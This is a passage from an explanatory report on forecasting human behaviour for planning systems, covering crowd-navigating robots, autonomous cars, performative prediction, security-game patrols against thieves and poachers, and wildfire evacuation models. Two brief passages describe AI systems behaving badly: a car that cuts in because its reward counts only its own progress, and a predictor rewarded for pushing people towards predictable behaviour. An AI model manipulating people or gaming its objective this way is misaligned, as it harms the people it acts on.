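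Comparable past decisions help in ordinary courts too. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) used documents filed before the outcome to forecast whether a lawsuit would end in a win, a loss or a settlement. The forecasts were right for about 60% of documents, compared with 45% for always choosing the most common outcome. The strongest predictor was how similar cases had ended. The system made high-confidence forecasts of a win or a loss for about one document in 20, and those were right at least 95% of the time. If the town's system can identify its most reliable forecasts in the same way, the town could act on those immediately and telephone the other residents.

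Detailed records about a person aren't enough for accurate prediction if they don't include repeated decisions. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when their children were 15. The data covered more than 4,000 families from the child's birth to age nine, with almost 13,000 variables. The best models accounted for only about 20% of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about 5% for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and job loss. They did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. The challenge came before modern language models, and an eviction depends on a landlord as well as a tenant, so the results don't set a limit on how well a system could forecast a person's choices. But they show that detailed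 records of someone's past may be of little use in predicting a particular event years later.

Most officials fall somewhere between these families and the justices. A mayor may order only one evacuation in a career, so there is no series of similar decisions to test a forecast on. General forecasting tests don't solve this problem, because an average over many questions doesn't show how well a model predicts any one official. For example, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) found that the best models of the time had better Brier scores than the human crowd on 464 questions, but worse ones than forecasters with strong track records.

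Even a well-documented person is hard to predict when two of their tendencies conflict. In *Thompson v. United States*, a man had been convicted of making false statements to a federal agency, and the question was whether the law also covered statements that were misleading but not false. Stiglitz's model predicted that Justices Alito and Thomas would uphold the conviction, but both voted to reverse. Stiglitz suggests that the model relied on their usual scepticism towards criminal defendants, when their commitment to the exact words of the law mattered more. Ana may have followed every official instruction for ten years and visited her father every evening. She never had to choose between the two before the fire, so her records can't show which she'll put first.

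## Planning around people who react to the plan

A planning system has to choose an action, and the action may change what people do. The system can score each action a by averaging its cost over the ways people might respond, h:

expected cost of a = Σ P(h | a)·cost(a, h)

P(h | a) is the probability that people respond with h if the system takes action a. A system that treats people as fixed uses P(h) instead, so it makes the same forecast for every plan.

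Suppose Ana has made one turn towards the clinic, and the system estimates a probability of 0.76 that she will detour there. One plan is to close the next junction to cars, to give the clinic's buses a clear road. If Ana is heading for the clinic, she will stop at the barrier and block the buses, causing a total of 40 minutes of delay across all of them. A second plan is to keep the junction open, which causes 10 minutes of delay whatever she does. A third is to tell her that a bus is collecting her father, and then close the junction. The announcement adds 2 minutes of delay and lowers the probability of a detour to 0.1.

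| Plan | Expected cost if 0.76 stays fixed | Expected cost if Ana responds |
|---|---|---|
| Close the junction | 0.76 × 40 = 30.4 | 30.4 |
| Hold it open | 10 | 10 |
| Announce a bus, then close | 2 + 0.76 × 40 = 32.4 | 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 6 |

The announcement is the best plan, but a system with a fixed forecast ranks it worst because, under that forecast, it adds a cost and changes nothing. The system therefore rejects it and holds the junction open.

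That conclusion depends on the figure of 0.1. The announcement is better than holding the junction open only if it brings the probability of a detour below 0.2. To judge whether it will, the town needs to know how people respond to announcements, which it can't learn from records of fires in which nobody announced a bus, however many it has.

### The freezing robot problem

Robots that move through crowds can fail for the same reason. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes the *freezing robot problem*. A robot predicts where each person nearby will walk and looks for a path that avoids them all. In a dense crowd it finds none, so it stops or makes a long and sometimes dangerous swerve.

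Uncertainty seems to be the cause, because the further ahead the robot looks, the larger the area where each person might be. Many engineers therefore tried to predict individuals more precisely. Trautman argues that even perfect predictions of each person's path wouldn't solve the problem. If several people are walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, an accurate forecast of their paths leaves no gap, although they would make room if the robot came forward. During one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

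Trautman's solution is to predict the paths of the robot and the people together. The model gives a low probability to combinations of paths that collide. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) explains that the robot finds the most probable combination, follows its own part of it until the next observation, and then repeats the calculation.

Suppose a driverless bus has to pull out of the clinic into a stream of cars. Drivers on this stretch slow down only 10% of the time, since they usually have no reason to. A system that predicts each driver separately calculates a 90% chance of a collision, so the bus never moves. A joint model might start from the same 10% but multiply the weight of any future with a collision by 0.01. If the bus pulls out, "the driver slows" has a weight of 0.1 and "the driver carries on" has a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The probability that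 the driver slows is then 0.1 / 0.109, or about 0.92.

Most of that 0.92 comes from assuming that drivers avoid collisions, so the figure would be badly wrong for a driver who couldn't see the bus through the smoke. The same assumption worked well for diners in daylight, in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology where Trautman recorded 488 runs of a robot moving among them. At densities near one person per square metre, the best joint model did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A method that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

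### Modelling a driver's response

With only one other driver, a system can calculate the response to each of its possible actions. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) applies this to an autonomous car. The model assumes that the driver sees what the car does and then chooses what is best for herself:

h*(a) = the response h that maximises R_driver(a, h)

best action = the action a that maximises R_car(a, h*(a))

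In a driving simulator, the car earned significantly more reward when it planned around drivers' reactions than when it treated drivers as obstacles to stay clear of. But this was the car's own reward, and a car rewarded only for getting ahead may earn a high reward by cutting in, because other drivers brake.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) therefore adds the other driver's inconvenience to the car's costs:

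C = C_self + λ·C_inconvenience

A λ of 0 gives a selfish car. Designers can estimate λ from how considerately people drive, or set it higher, especially when the car has no passengers. Like the selfish car, the system in Ana's example leaves out how its plans affect other people, since it counts only delays to buses. If Ana sat at the barrier for half an hour without blocking anyone, the system would not count her wait.

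### When a person stops fitting the model

A model of someone's response can also be wrong about what she is trying to do. In noisy-rational choice, a low value of the number b usually means that a person chooses carelessly. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) interprets a low b as a sign that the model explains her behaviour badly, perhaps because her goal isn't on its list. After each action, the system uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of several possible values of b, just as goal inference does for a list of possible goals.

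Suppose the system assumes that a driver is leaving town. It starts with a probability of 0.8 that b is 0.5 per minute, which means the model describes him well, and 0.2 that b is 0, which means it is no better than a coin toss. At each crossing, turning off the main road would add four minutes to his trip. He turns off twice:

| Unexpected turns | Probability that the model fits | Probability that he takes the expected road next |
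|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

The system still can't identify his destination, but its forecast now covers more roads, so a cautious plan will leave more of them clear. Fisac and colleagues also give older observations less weight, so confidence can recover if the person becomes predictable again.

They tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, with a simulated drone that had to cross the same space. In one set-up, people walked round a coffee spill that the drone's model didn't include. The drone that updated b kept further away from them than drones with a fixed high or low b, and reached its destination faster. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, the drone that updated b was about as safe as the others and several seconds faster. When the model was complete, all three drones did about equally well.

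The recorded walkers couldn't react to the drone, and the method assumes that people don't react to it. So although it's useful for detecting failed forecasts, it can't predict how Ana will respond to an announcement. In a crowd it could even bring back the freezing problem, because wider predictions leave fewer clear paths.

### Partners in the Overcooked game

A program can also learn by trial and error how to work with a partner. In *self-play*, the partner is a copy of the program itself. Self-play has produced excellent players of competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players.

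Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested self-play in a simple version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen and score points by cooking and serving onion soup. Programs trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a simulated human modelled on recorded games between people. Programs trained with a different imitation of people did much better with that simulated human.

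The researchers then paired 60 people with the programs in five kitchen layouts. The program trained with a human model scored higher than the self-play programs in three layouts and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people learned to work around the self-play programs' habits. In one kitchen, for example, the self-play programs kept bumping into their human partners until the humans gave way.

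The study also shows a risk of planning with a model of a human. One program searched for the best plan given its model of its partner. It did well when it had the simulated human's exact policy, but with a model learned from other people's games, it got stuck in loops and could do much worse. A system that plans in detail around Ana's predicted response needs to check after each step that the prediction is still right.

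In more recent work, programs train with many partners in many kitchens. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) first trained several programs by self-play in randomly generated kitchens. They saved copies of each program early, midway and late in its training to get partners of different skill. A new program then learned to cooperate with all these partners and to predict what would happen next in the game, which requires anticipating the partner's moves.

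In a test with 73 people and two kitchens, the new program scored significantly higher than five earlier methods, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the other five programs had trained specifically for them. It also adapted to its partner's skill in at least some situations. With a well-trained partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to finish filling the other one, while with a weaker partner it made sure that at least one soup got cooked.

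The program used no human data in training, so varied artificial partners can largely replace a model of people. But none of the programs it was compared with in the human test had trained with a human model either, so the test doesn't show which approach is better. Also, both players in Overcooked want the same thing, whereas Ana's first concern is her father and the town has to move 4,000 people.

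### Drivers who learn

People's responses also depend on how a system usually behaves. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) used a driving simulator to model how people speed up or slow down around an autonomous car. The responses differed significantly depending on whether the car yielded, refused to yield, or reacted to the driver. A model fitted to drivers who meet cautious buses may therefore fail once the buses become more assertive.

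Responses also change with experience. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) tested cars that used a model of how drivers respond to make those drivers slow down. This worked at first, but over repeated encounters people learned to ignore the car or to anticipate and avoid it. In an online study, they passed it more often at the end than at the beginning. The town's announcement could lose its effect in the same way, particularly if the promised bus once failed to arrive. The system would then need to estimate the 0.1 again.

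### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can influence people even if nobody intends it to. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a traffic forecast changes the traffic when drivers avoid the roads it shows as busy. The *performative risk* of a model with settings θ is its average error on the outcomes that occur when people use it:

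PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with outcomes Z drawn from D(θ)

D(θ) is the distribution of outcomes with model θ in use. When forecasts go wrong, the usual remedy is to retrain the model on the latest outcomes:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

If repeated retraining converges, it reaches a *stable point*. This is a model that helps to produce outcomes no other model would fit better, so retraining it again changes nothing.

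Suppose the town publishes the share of drivers it expects to use the hill road, and more drivers avoid that road when the forecast is high. The actual share is 0.8 minus half the forecast. Each time, the town replaces its forecast with the share it last observed:

| Round | Forecast | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The forecasts approach 0.53, where forecast and outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function meets certain conditions and outcomes don't respond too strongly to the model. When the forecast is a single number scored by squared error, as here, the outcome must change by less than the forecast does. If every driver avoided the hill road whenever the forecast was at least one half, and used it otherwise, the forecasts would alternate between 0 and 1 forever.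 *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes methods that slow retraining to prevent large jumps.

A stable forecast doesn't always have the smallest possible error. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias grows with the forecast. In one version, a forecast of 75% heads is stable because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% overstates the chance of heads, which rises to only 77%, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because a more biased coin is easier to predict. A system trained only to minimise its error can therefore be rewarded for pushing people towards predictable behaviour, a danger that a later section covers. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk, which is the average error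 after people react to the model.

Low error doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Suppose few residents of one street own cars. If the town sends a bus, 90% of the street's residents will leave, but without one only 20% will. Buses are scarce, so the town sends them only to streets where it expects at least half the residents to leave.

| Forecast share leaving | Does the town send a bus? | Actual share leaving |
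|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 20% |
| 90% | Yes | 90% |

Both forecasts are accurate and stable. If no bus has ever gone to the street, the records will show that 20% of residents leave, and the system will forecast 20%. The town will send no bus, and the next fire will confirm the forecast. Retraining can't reveal the mistake, because the town never observes what would happen if it sent a bus.

Medical researchers worry about the same problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter expected survival, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it better. They then die sooner, which makes the model even better at distinguishing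 patients who will live longer from those who won't. The paper's simulations show that the effect doesn't require unusually powerful treatments. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger when doctors withhold life support from patients with a low predicted chance of survival.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple setting in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that a model can't be well calibrated both before and after its introduction if it changes any outcomes. A useful model may therefore look worse once people act on it. If the town instead sent buses to the streets with the *lowest* forecasts, 90% of the residents in the example would leave, and the forecast of 20% would look like a serious error. An official who checked only accuracy might withdraw a system that was saving lives.

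The researchers recommend testing such a model by giving it to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then comparing what happens to their patients. In its drills, the town could similarly choose at random which streets get a bus and compare how many people leave. It could also announce the buses to a random half of patients' relatives to estimate how much an announcement reduces detours to the clinic, although people may respond differently in a real fire.

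## Predicting attackers who risk being caught

Unlike most residents who react to the town's plans, thieves are trying to defeat them. Suppose the fire has passed, the evacuated streets will stay empty for weeks, and the town has one patrol car to guard a pharmacy and a hardware shop. If the car is parked outside the pharmacy every night, thieves will notice and break into the hardware shop. The planning system therefore picks which shop to guard at random each night, with fixed probabilities. A shop's *coverage* is the probability that the car is guarding it.

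Game theorists call this a *security game*. The defender commits to a probability of guarding each target, called its coverage. The attacker watches long enough to learn these probabilities, then picks a target without knowing where the guard will be that night. Being watched can help the defender, because an attacker who sees heavy coverage at a valuable target may settle for a less valuable one.

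### Three models of the attacker

Suppose a thief gains 8 from the pharmacy or 3 from the hardware shop if the car is elsewhere, and −3 if it catches him at either. His expected utility from a target with coverage c, reward R and penalty P is:

U = c·P + (1 − c)·R

When coverage is 0.6 at the pharmacy and 0.4 at the hardware shop, the pharmacy is worth 1.4 to the thief and the hardware shop 0.6, so a perfectly rational thief picks the pharmacy. If coverage changes to 0.7 at the pharmacy and 0.3 at the hardware shop, the pharmacy is worth 0.3 and the hardware shop 1.2, so he switches to the hardware shop with certainty.

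*Quantal response* is noisy-rational choice applied to a game, using the thief's expected utility for each target. *Subjective utility quantal response*, or SUQR, replaces expected utility with a weighted sum:

P(target) ∝ exp(w₁·coverage + w₂·reward + w₃·penalty)

In this model the thief weighs up three numbers separately and never multiplies a reward by his chance of getting it. With invented weights of −8, 0.4 and 0.1, the pharmacy at 0.6 coverage scores −4.8 + 3.2 − 0.3 = −1.9, and the hardware shop scores −2.3. The models then give these probabilities that he picks the pharmacy:

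| Coverage of the pharmacy | Rational | Quantal response, b = 0.76 | SUQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% | 65% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 34% | 23% |

The choice of model changes the best patrol. Suppose the town loses whatever the thief gains, and nothing if the car catches him:

| Coverage of the pharmacy | Expected loss, rational thief | Expected loss, SUQR thief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.20 | 2.64 |
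| 0.65 | 1.95 | 2.29 |
| 0.70 | 2.10 | 2.17 |
| 0.73 | 2.19 | 2.19 |

Against a rational thief, the best coverage of the pharmacy is about 0.65, just enough to make him choose the hardware shop. At 0.64 he goes back to the pharmacy, and the expected loss jumps to 2.88. The SUQR thief becomes gradually less likely to choose the pharmacy as coverage rises, so the best coverage against him is about 0.7.

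At 0.73 the town loses about 2.2 whichever shop he picks, so it hardly needs a model of him. This caution adds almost nothing to the town's loss when there are two shops, but when there are many targets, a defender who prepares equally for every possible choice can waste guards on places that hardly anyone attacks.

### Experiments with human attackers

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, tested such models with an online game based on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Players chose which of eight gates to attack. Three gates were guarded, and players knew each gate's chance of being guarded, its reward and its penalty. In games that the researchers hadn't used to tune the models, the model of a perfectly rational attacker predicted the wrong gate for 67% of choices, and the prospect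 theory model did so for 71%. Picking a gate at random would be wrong about 88% of the time.

Quantal response was also wrong for 67%, because the gate it rates most likely to be attacked is always the one a rational attacker would choose. It better predicted how attacks would spread over the gates, with a distance of 0.23 between the predicted and actual shares, compared with 0.76 for the rational model. Patrols designed with quantal response did significantly better than patrols for a rational attacker in six of seven games, and better than patrols for the worst case in all seven. In one game, about 10% of players attacked a gate with a reward of 1 and a penalty of −10, which two rival methods had given almost no coverage because a sensible attacker had better options.

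Nguyen, Yang and colleagues introduced SUQR in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013). They fitted its weights to the choices of 33 people and got −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. An extra ten percentage points of coverage therefore put players off about as much as losing 2.7 points of reward. In a test on 100 other games, SUQR's predictions were statistically compatible with people's choices in 51% of games, compared with 8% for quantal response.

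The stronger rival was MATCH, which limits what the defender loses if the attacker departs from his best choice, without forecasting what he will do. It had beaten quantal response in earlier trials. Patrols based on SUQR did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 games and worse in one. When Nguyen and colleagues improved MATCH, partly by giving it SUQR's weights, SUQR's lead shrank to five games against three. They had also picked games in which the competing patrols differed, so the results exaggerate how often the choice of method matters.

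The same patrols were also tested against 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, although the weights came from ordinary online workers. The patrols did better than those designed for a rational attacker in all 22 games, and significantly better in 19. The experts' choices were only slightly closer to rational than the online workers', with a fitted b of 0.91 compared with 0.77. But a player who gets caught loses points, while a real attacker may go to prison or die.

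Results from several of these experiments conflict with prospect theory on small probabilities. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* reports that people didn't weight probabilities as the theory predicts, although adding a probability weighting to SUQR improved its forecasts. Fang (2024), in *Human Behavior Modeling and Resource Allocation in Security Applications*, describes a repeated game in which the fitted weighting was S-shaped, meaning that players gave small chances of capture too little weight. If thieves think this way, a shop that the car guards one night in 20 gets less protection than that figure suggests.

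### Coast Guard patrols in Boston

In April 2011 the US Coast Guard began using a system called PROTECT to schedule its patrols in the Port of Boston. An, Shieh and colleagues believed it was the first use of quantal response in real security work (*PROTECT*, 2012). The system groups nearby targets into nine patrol areas, lists the possible routes and activities, and calculates how often to use each one. Risk analysts supplied the value of each target, based on factors such as deaths and economic damage.

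An and colleagues didn't estimate b from real attacks. They reasoned that an attacker would choose almost at random if b were 0.5 and nearly always pick the best target if it were 4, so a plausible value lay in between. Assuming 1.5 gave the best average result in simulations across that range. When they also simulated crews who covered targets somewhat more or less often than planned, the quantal-response schedule beat the schedule for a rational attacker at every value of b they tested. This can happen because a patrol tuned to a rational thief may fail after a tiny error, as the pharmacy example shows.

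Coast Guard records show that, before PROTECT, patrols peaked on one day of the week and almost stopped on another, and the most valuable targets didn't consistently get the most visits. Afterwards, patrols no longer almost stopped on any day, and valuable targets got more visits all week. A team of mock attackers judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also reported more illegal activity, although they had no more boats than before.

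This is good evidence that the patrols became harder to predict. It is weaker evidence about whether quantal response describes terrorists, because the mock attackers worked for the Coast Guard and there was no comparison port. Crews also received better guidance in the same period, and a rise in reported crime could mean more crime or better detection.

### Patrols against poachers

Poachers attack far more often than terrorists, so there is more data on their behaviour. Many use snares, simple traps that can cost as little as $0.50, according to *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018). The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) divides a park into one-kilometre squares and uses past patrols, terrain and other features to predict where rangers will find signs of poaching.

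*AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes two early tests in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. In the first, rangers visited two rarely patrolled areas where the model predicted high risk, and found more snares in a month than in 91% of past months. In the second, rangers visited 27 areas over eight months and found ten times as many snares per kilometre where predicted risk was high as where it was low.

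*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports more careful trials in Murchison Falls, also in Uganda, and in Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary. The researchers again chose places with few past patrols, and they didn't tell rangers which had high predicted risk. The results give the share of patrolled squares where rangers found poaching:

| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
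| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first Srepok trial is more convincing than those in Murchison Falls because its rangers walked about the same distance per square at every level of risk. In the first Murchison Falls trial, rangers walked about three times as far in each high-risk square as in each low-risk one, and they made fewer finds per kilometre in the high-risk squares. The Srepok rangers also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with their usual 200 or 300, but this is weaker evidence because ranger numbers and poaching both change from year to year. All four trials tested whether the model could predict where rangers would find poaching, not whether its patrols reduce poaching.

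Two gaps in the records limit any such model. The first is that successes are rare. Over six years, only 155 of Srepok's 43,269 records, each for one square in one period, showed poaching. The second is that rangers record only the poaching they find:

P(recorded) = P(attack)·P(found | attack)

Suppose poachers have a 30% chance of setting snares in a dense forest square, and rangers find those snares 20% of the time. In an open square, the figures are 10% and 80%. Poaching is three times as likely in the forest, but rangers are less likely to record it there (6% against 8%). A program that treats an empty record as proof that nobody came will send rangers to the wrong square. PAWS reduces this problem by giving less weight to an empty record from a square that rangers barely patrolled.

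When *Stay Ahead of Poachers* plans routes, it lowers a square's predicted finds, g, according to how uncertain the prediction is:

score = g − β·g·ν

Here ν is the uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how cautious the plan is. With β = 1, a square with g = 0.4 and ν = 0.5 scores 0.2, which ranks it below a square with g = 0.3 and ν = 0.1, which scores 0.27. The reported 30% gain in detected snares comes from scoring the plans with this same formula, so it isn't a field result. The rule also keeps rangers away from poorly known squares, where they would learn most from a visit, so gaps in the data can persist, as with the street that never got a bus.

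*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) forecasts poaching with a *diffusion model*, a newer kind of model that learns to turn random noise into realistic patterns of snares. On records of real poaching, its average squared error was 23.46, only about 3% lower than an older method's 24.21. A simple linear method scored 24.40. The planning half may matter more. It assumes that poachers' behaviour differs from the forecast by no more than a set amount, then picks the randomised patrols that do best in the worst case within that limit.

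### Attackers who learn

Someone who attacks repeatedly can't watch every patrol, so he may rely on out-of-date information. Fang describes a model in which poachers respond to a weighted average of recent patrols. The defender can exploit the delay. If the SUQR thief always reacts to last week's coverage, the town can alternate between guarding the pharmacy with probability 0.8 one week and 0.4 the next. He keeps going to the wrong shop, and the average expected loss falls from 2.17 to about 1.5. But if he works out the pattern and reacts to the current week's coverage, the loss rises to about 3.5. With the cautious coverage of 0.73, the town loses about 2.2 whatever he knows.

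Attackers also learn from whether their earlier attacks succeeded. Fang describes a repeated game that 40 people played over 35 weeks. In a model called SHARP, a target becomes more attractive to a player after a success at a similar target, and less attractive after a failure.

*Instance-based* models also simulate memory. In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Tambe and colleagues (2021) had people play employees who steal data from one of six computers while a guard monitored two of them. After choosing a computer, some players saw a warning that it was monitored, and could withdraw. Players who chose a monitored computer were always warned, but the system also sent enough false warnings that attacking after a warning earned nothing on average. A perfectly rational player would withdraw at every warning and so attack in 33% of rounds, but people attacked in 79%.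 Telling them how often warnings were false made no significant difference.

The model stores each attempt as a memory of the situation, the action and the outcome. It averages the outcomes of similar past attempts, giving recent ones more weight, and predicts an attack if the average is above zero. With the model's standard settings, and ignoring random noise, a memory's weight is inversely proportional to the square root of its age. Suppose a player won 5 points one round ago and lost 5 points four rounds ago, both after a warning. The weights are 1 and 0.5, so the average is +1.7 and the model predicts that he will attack. If the win and the loss were swapped, the average would be −1.7 and the model would predict that he will withdraw.

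The model also stores what the player expected as a memory. If he expected 1.7 and lost 5, the two memories average −1.7, so the loss discourages him less than it should. Cranford and colleagues consider this a form of confirmation bias and use it to explain why people kept attacking.

The simulated attack rates were typically within four percentage points of the real ones. The researchers had revised the model after testing an earlier version without remembered expectations, in which simulated attackers attacked after only about half of warnings, while people attacked after nearly three-quarters. The close fit is therefore partly due to adjustments made with knowledge of how people had behaved. The model was also less accurate when it used the stated rate of false warnings, apparently because people ignored that rate.

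### Group averages and individual attackers

Nguyen and colleagues say that SUQR describes a population, because they had too little data on each player. When a model gives a probability for "the attacker", it can be mistaken for a prediction about one person. In the experiment by Cranford and colleagues, players attacked in 79% of rounds on average, but almost half of them attacked in more than 95%. Runs of the memory model varied in much the same way, so it can reproduce the range of behaviour in a group, but this doesn't show that anyone could predict how often a particular player would attack.

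A 60% chance of an attack on the pharmacy could mean that every thief picks it 60% of the time, or that 60% of thieves always pick it and the rest never do. The best patrol for the first night is the same in both cases. After a break-in at the pharmacy, though, the chance that the same thief will choose it again is 60% in the first case and 100% in the second. To find out which is right, the town needs several break-ins that it can trace to one person, which unsolved burglaries don't provide.

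## Predicting how people respond to danger and coercion

Thieves and poachers choose the risks they take, unlike people who are in the path of a fire or who receive a threat. A planning system has to predict which of these people will act, when they will act, and what would change their minds. It needs separate models for hazards, such as fires, and for coercive threats.

### From warning to action

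Much evacuation research uses the *protective action decision model*, which Lindell and Perry based on studies of how people respond to disasters (*The Protective Action Decision Model*, 2012). People learn about a hazard from their surroundings, from what others do, and from warnings. *User Compliance With the Health Emergency and Disaster Management System* explains that this information has to reach people, and that they have to pay attention to it and understand it. They then form views about the threat, the ways they could protect themselves, and the authorities and other people involved.

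*Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* divides the decision into five steps. The person asks whether the threat is real, whether she needs to protect herself, what she could do, which option is best, and whether to do it now. At any point she may look for more information instead. When Ana read the first evacuation message, for example, she might have believed it but judged that her father was in more danger than her. Driving to the clinic would then be her protective action, although the town would count it as ignoring the order.

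The model has no formula, but a town can make a rough forecast by multiplying the probabilities that a resident gets through each stage:

P(leave) = P(notice)·P(believe | notice)·P(judge it personal | believe)·P(go | judge it personal)

If these four probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, about 40% of residents leave. Repeating the message until everyone notices it raises the share who leave to 45%. Naming the streets at risk might instead raise the third probability to 0.9 and the share who leave to 52%.

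People sometimes skip stages. *Decoding cooperation-oriented protective behavior amid public health crisis* (2026) points out that when time is short, a message from a trusted authority can make people act immediately. Multiplying the probabilities of each stage would then underestimate how many people leave. *How IoT Enables the Protective Action Decision Model (PADM) During a Wildfire* (2026) notes that the model needs adapting for Australian bushfires, where residents have to choose between staying and leaving.

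### Who evacuates, and when

Household records are more useful for predicting how people will evacuate than when they will leave. Polock, Dutta and Das (2026), in *Characterizing and Predicting Wildfire Evacuation Behavior*, analysed an online survey of 853 people in fire-prone parts of California, Colorado and Oregon. Their best program used household characteristics to predict whether people took a private vehicle, and was right 89% of the time. Private vehicles were so common, though, that guessing "private" for everyone would probably score well too. The program was right only 62% of the time about whether people left within about 20 minutes or later. Polock and colleagues think timing is hard to predict because it depends on smoke, alerts and how close the fire is, which household records don't include. A town can therefore work out in advance which streets need buses, but it needs live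 information to forecast when the road will fill up.

*From Perceptions to Decisions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models against real evacuation decisions, using surveys that residents answered five to 15 months after the Carr, Kincade and Marshall wildfires in the United States. Its system, FLARE, follows the protective action decision model. A language model uses a resident's other survey answers to estimate how much danger they saw to their life and home. It then reasons step by step to predict whether they evacuated. The prompt includes notes on the model's earlier mistakes about similar residents.

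| Method | All three fires | Trained on Marshall, tested on Kincade | Trained on Kincade, tested on Marshall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE with Claude 3.5 | 89.5% | 76.5% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 73.8% | 73.3% | 57.1% |
| Logistic regression, a standard statistical method | 69.7% | 65% | 62% |
| "Everyone leaves" (approximate) | 75% | 81% | 54% |

On the combined surveys, GPT-4o alone did about as well as predicting that everyone would leave, while FLARE clearly did better. But when FLARE learned from the Marshall Fire, where 54% of respondents left, and predicted the Kincade Fire, where 81% did, it did worse than predicting that everyone would leave. It still identified 87% of the people who stayed, none of whom the simpler prediction can identify, although only 43% of those it expected to stay did. A town with enough staff to phone everyone expected to stay might still prefer FLARE's forecast.

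FLARE's estimates of people's perceptions were less accurate. It tended to give moderate scores to residents who had reported very high or very low risk, which matters because extreme perceptions often drive decisions. The residents' reports may also be unreliable, because they answered months later and those who had left may have remembered the danger as greater than it seemed at the time.

Predictions of who will evacuate before a hurricane can also transfer badly between places. *PASM* (Qian and Dong, 2026) used a survey of 822 people in Texas, Florida and Georgia after Hurricanes Harvey and Irma. The survey covered demographics, past experience, risk perception and the share of neighbours who had left. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning program, was trained on 100 Florida examples and predicted 86% of decisions correctly in both Florida and Texas, but only 69% in Georgia. GPT-5-mini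 fell from 87% in Florida to 79% in Georgia. The paper gives Georgia's evacuation rate as 70%, so XGBoost did no better there than predicting that everyone would leave.

When Qian and Dong gave the programs each person's own perception of the storm's risk, XGBoost's accuracy in Georgia rose by about one percentage point and GPT-5-mini's by less than three. If people in different states differed only in how dangerous they thought the storm was, this information should have closed most of the gap. People who see the same risk therefore seem to make different decisions in different places. This counts against forecasts that rely on risk perception alone, but less against the full protective action decision model, which also includes people's views of their options and of the authorities.

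Qian and Dong's system, PASM, finds simple formulas for different groups of people and uses 100 responses from Georgia to learn which formulas to apply there. It predicted 77% of evacuation decisions correctly in a final test in Georgia, compared with 69% for both XGBoost and GPT-5-mini. The scores all correspond to whole numbers of people out of 26, so the test may have included only 26 people. If so, PASM predicted just two more of them correctly than the other models did. All three types of formula include the share of neighbours who left, which a town can't know until the evacuation is under way.

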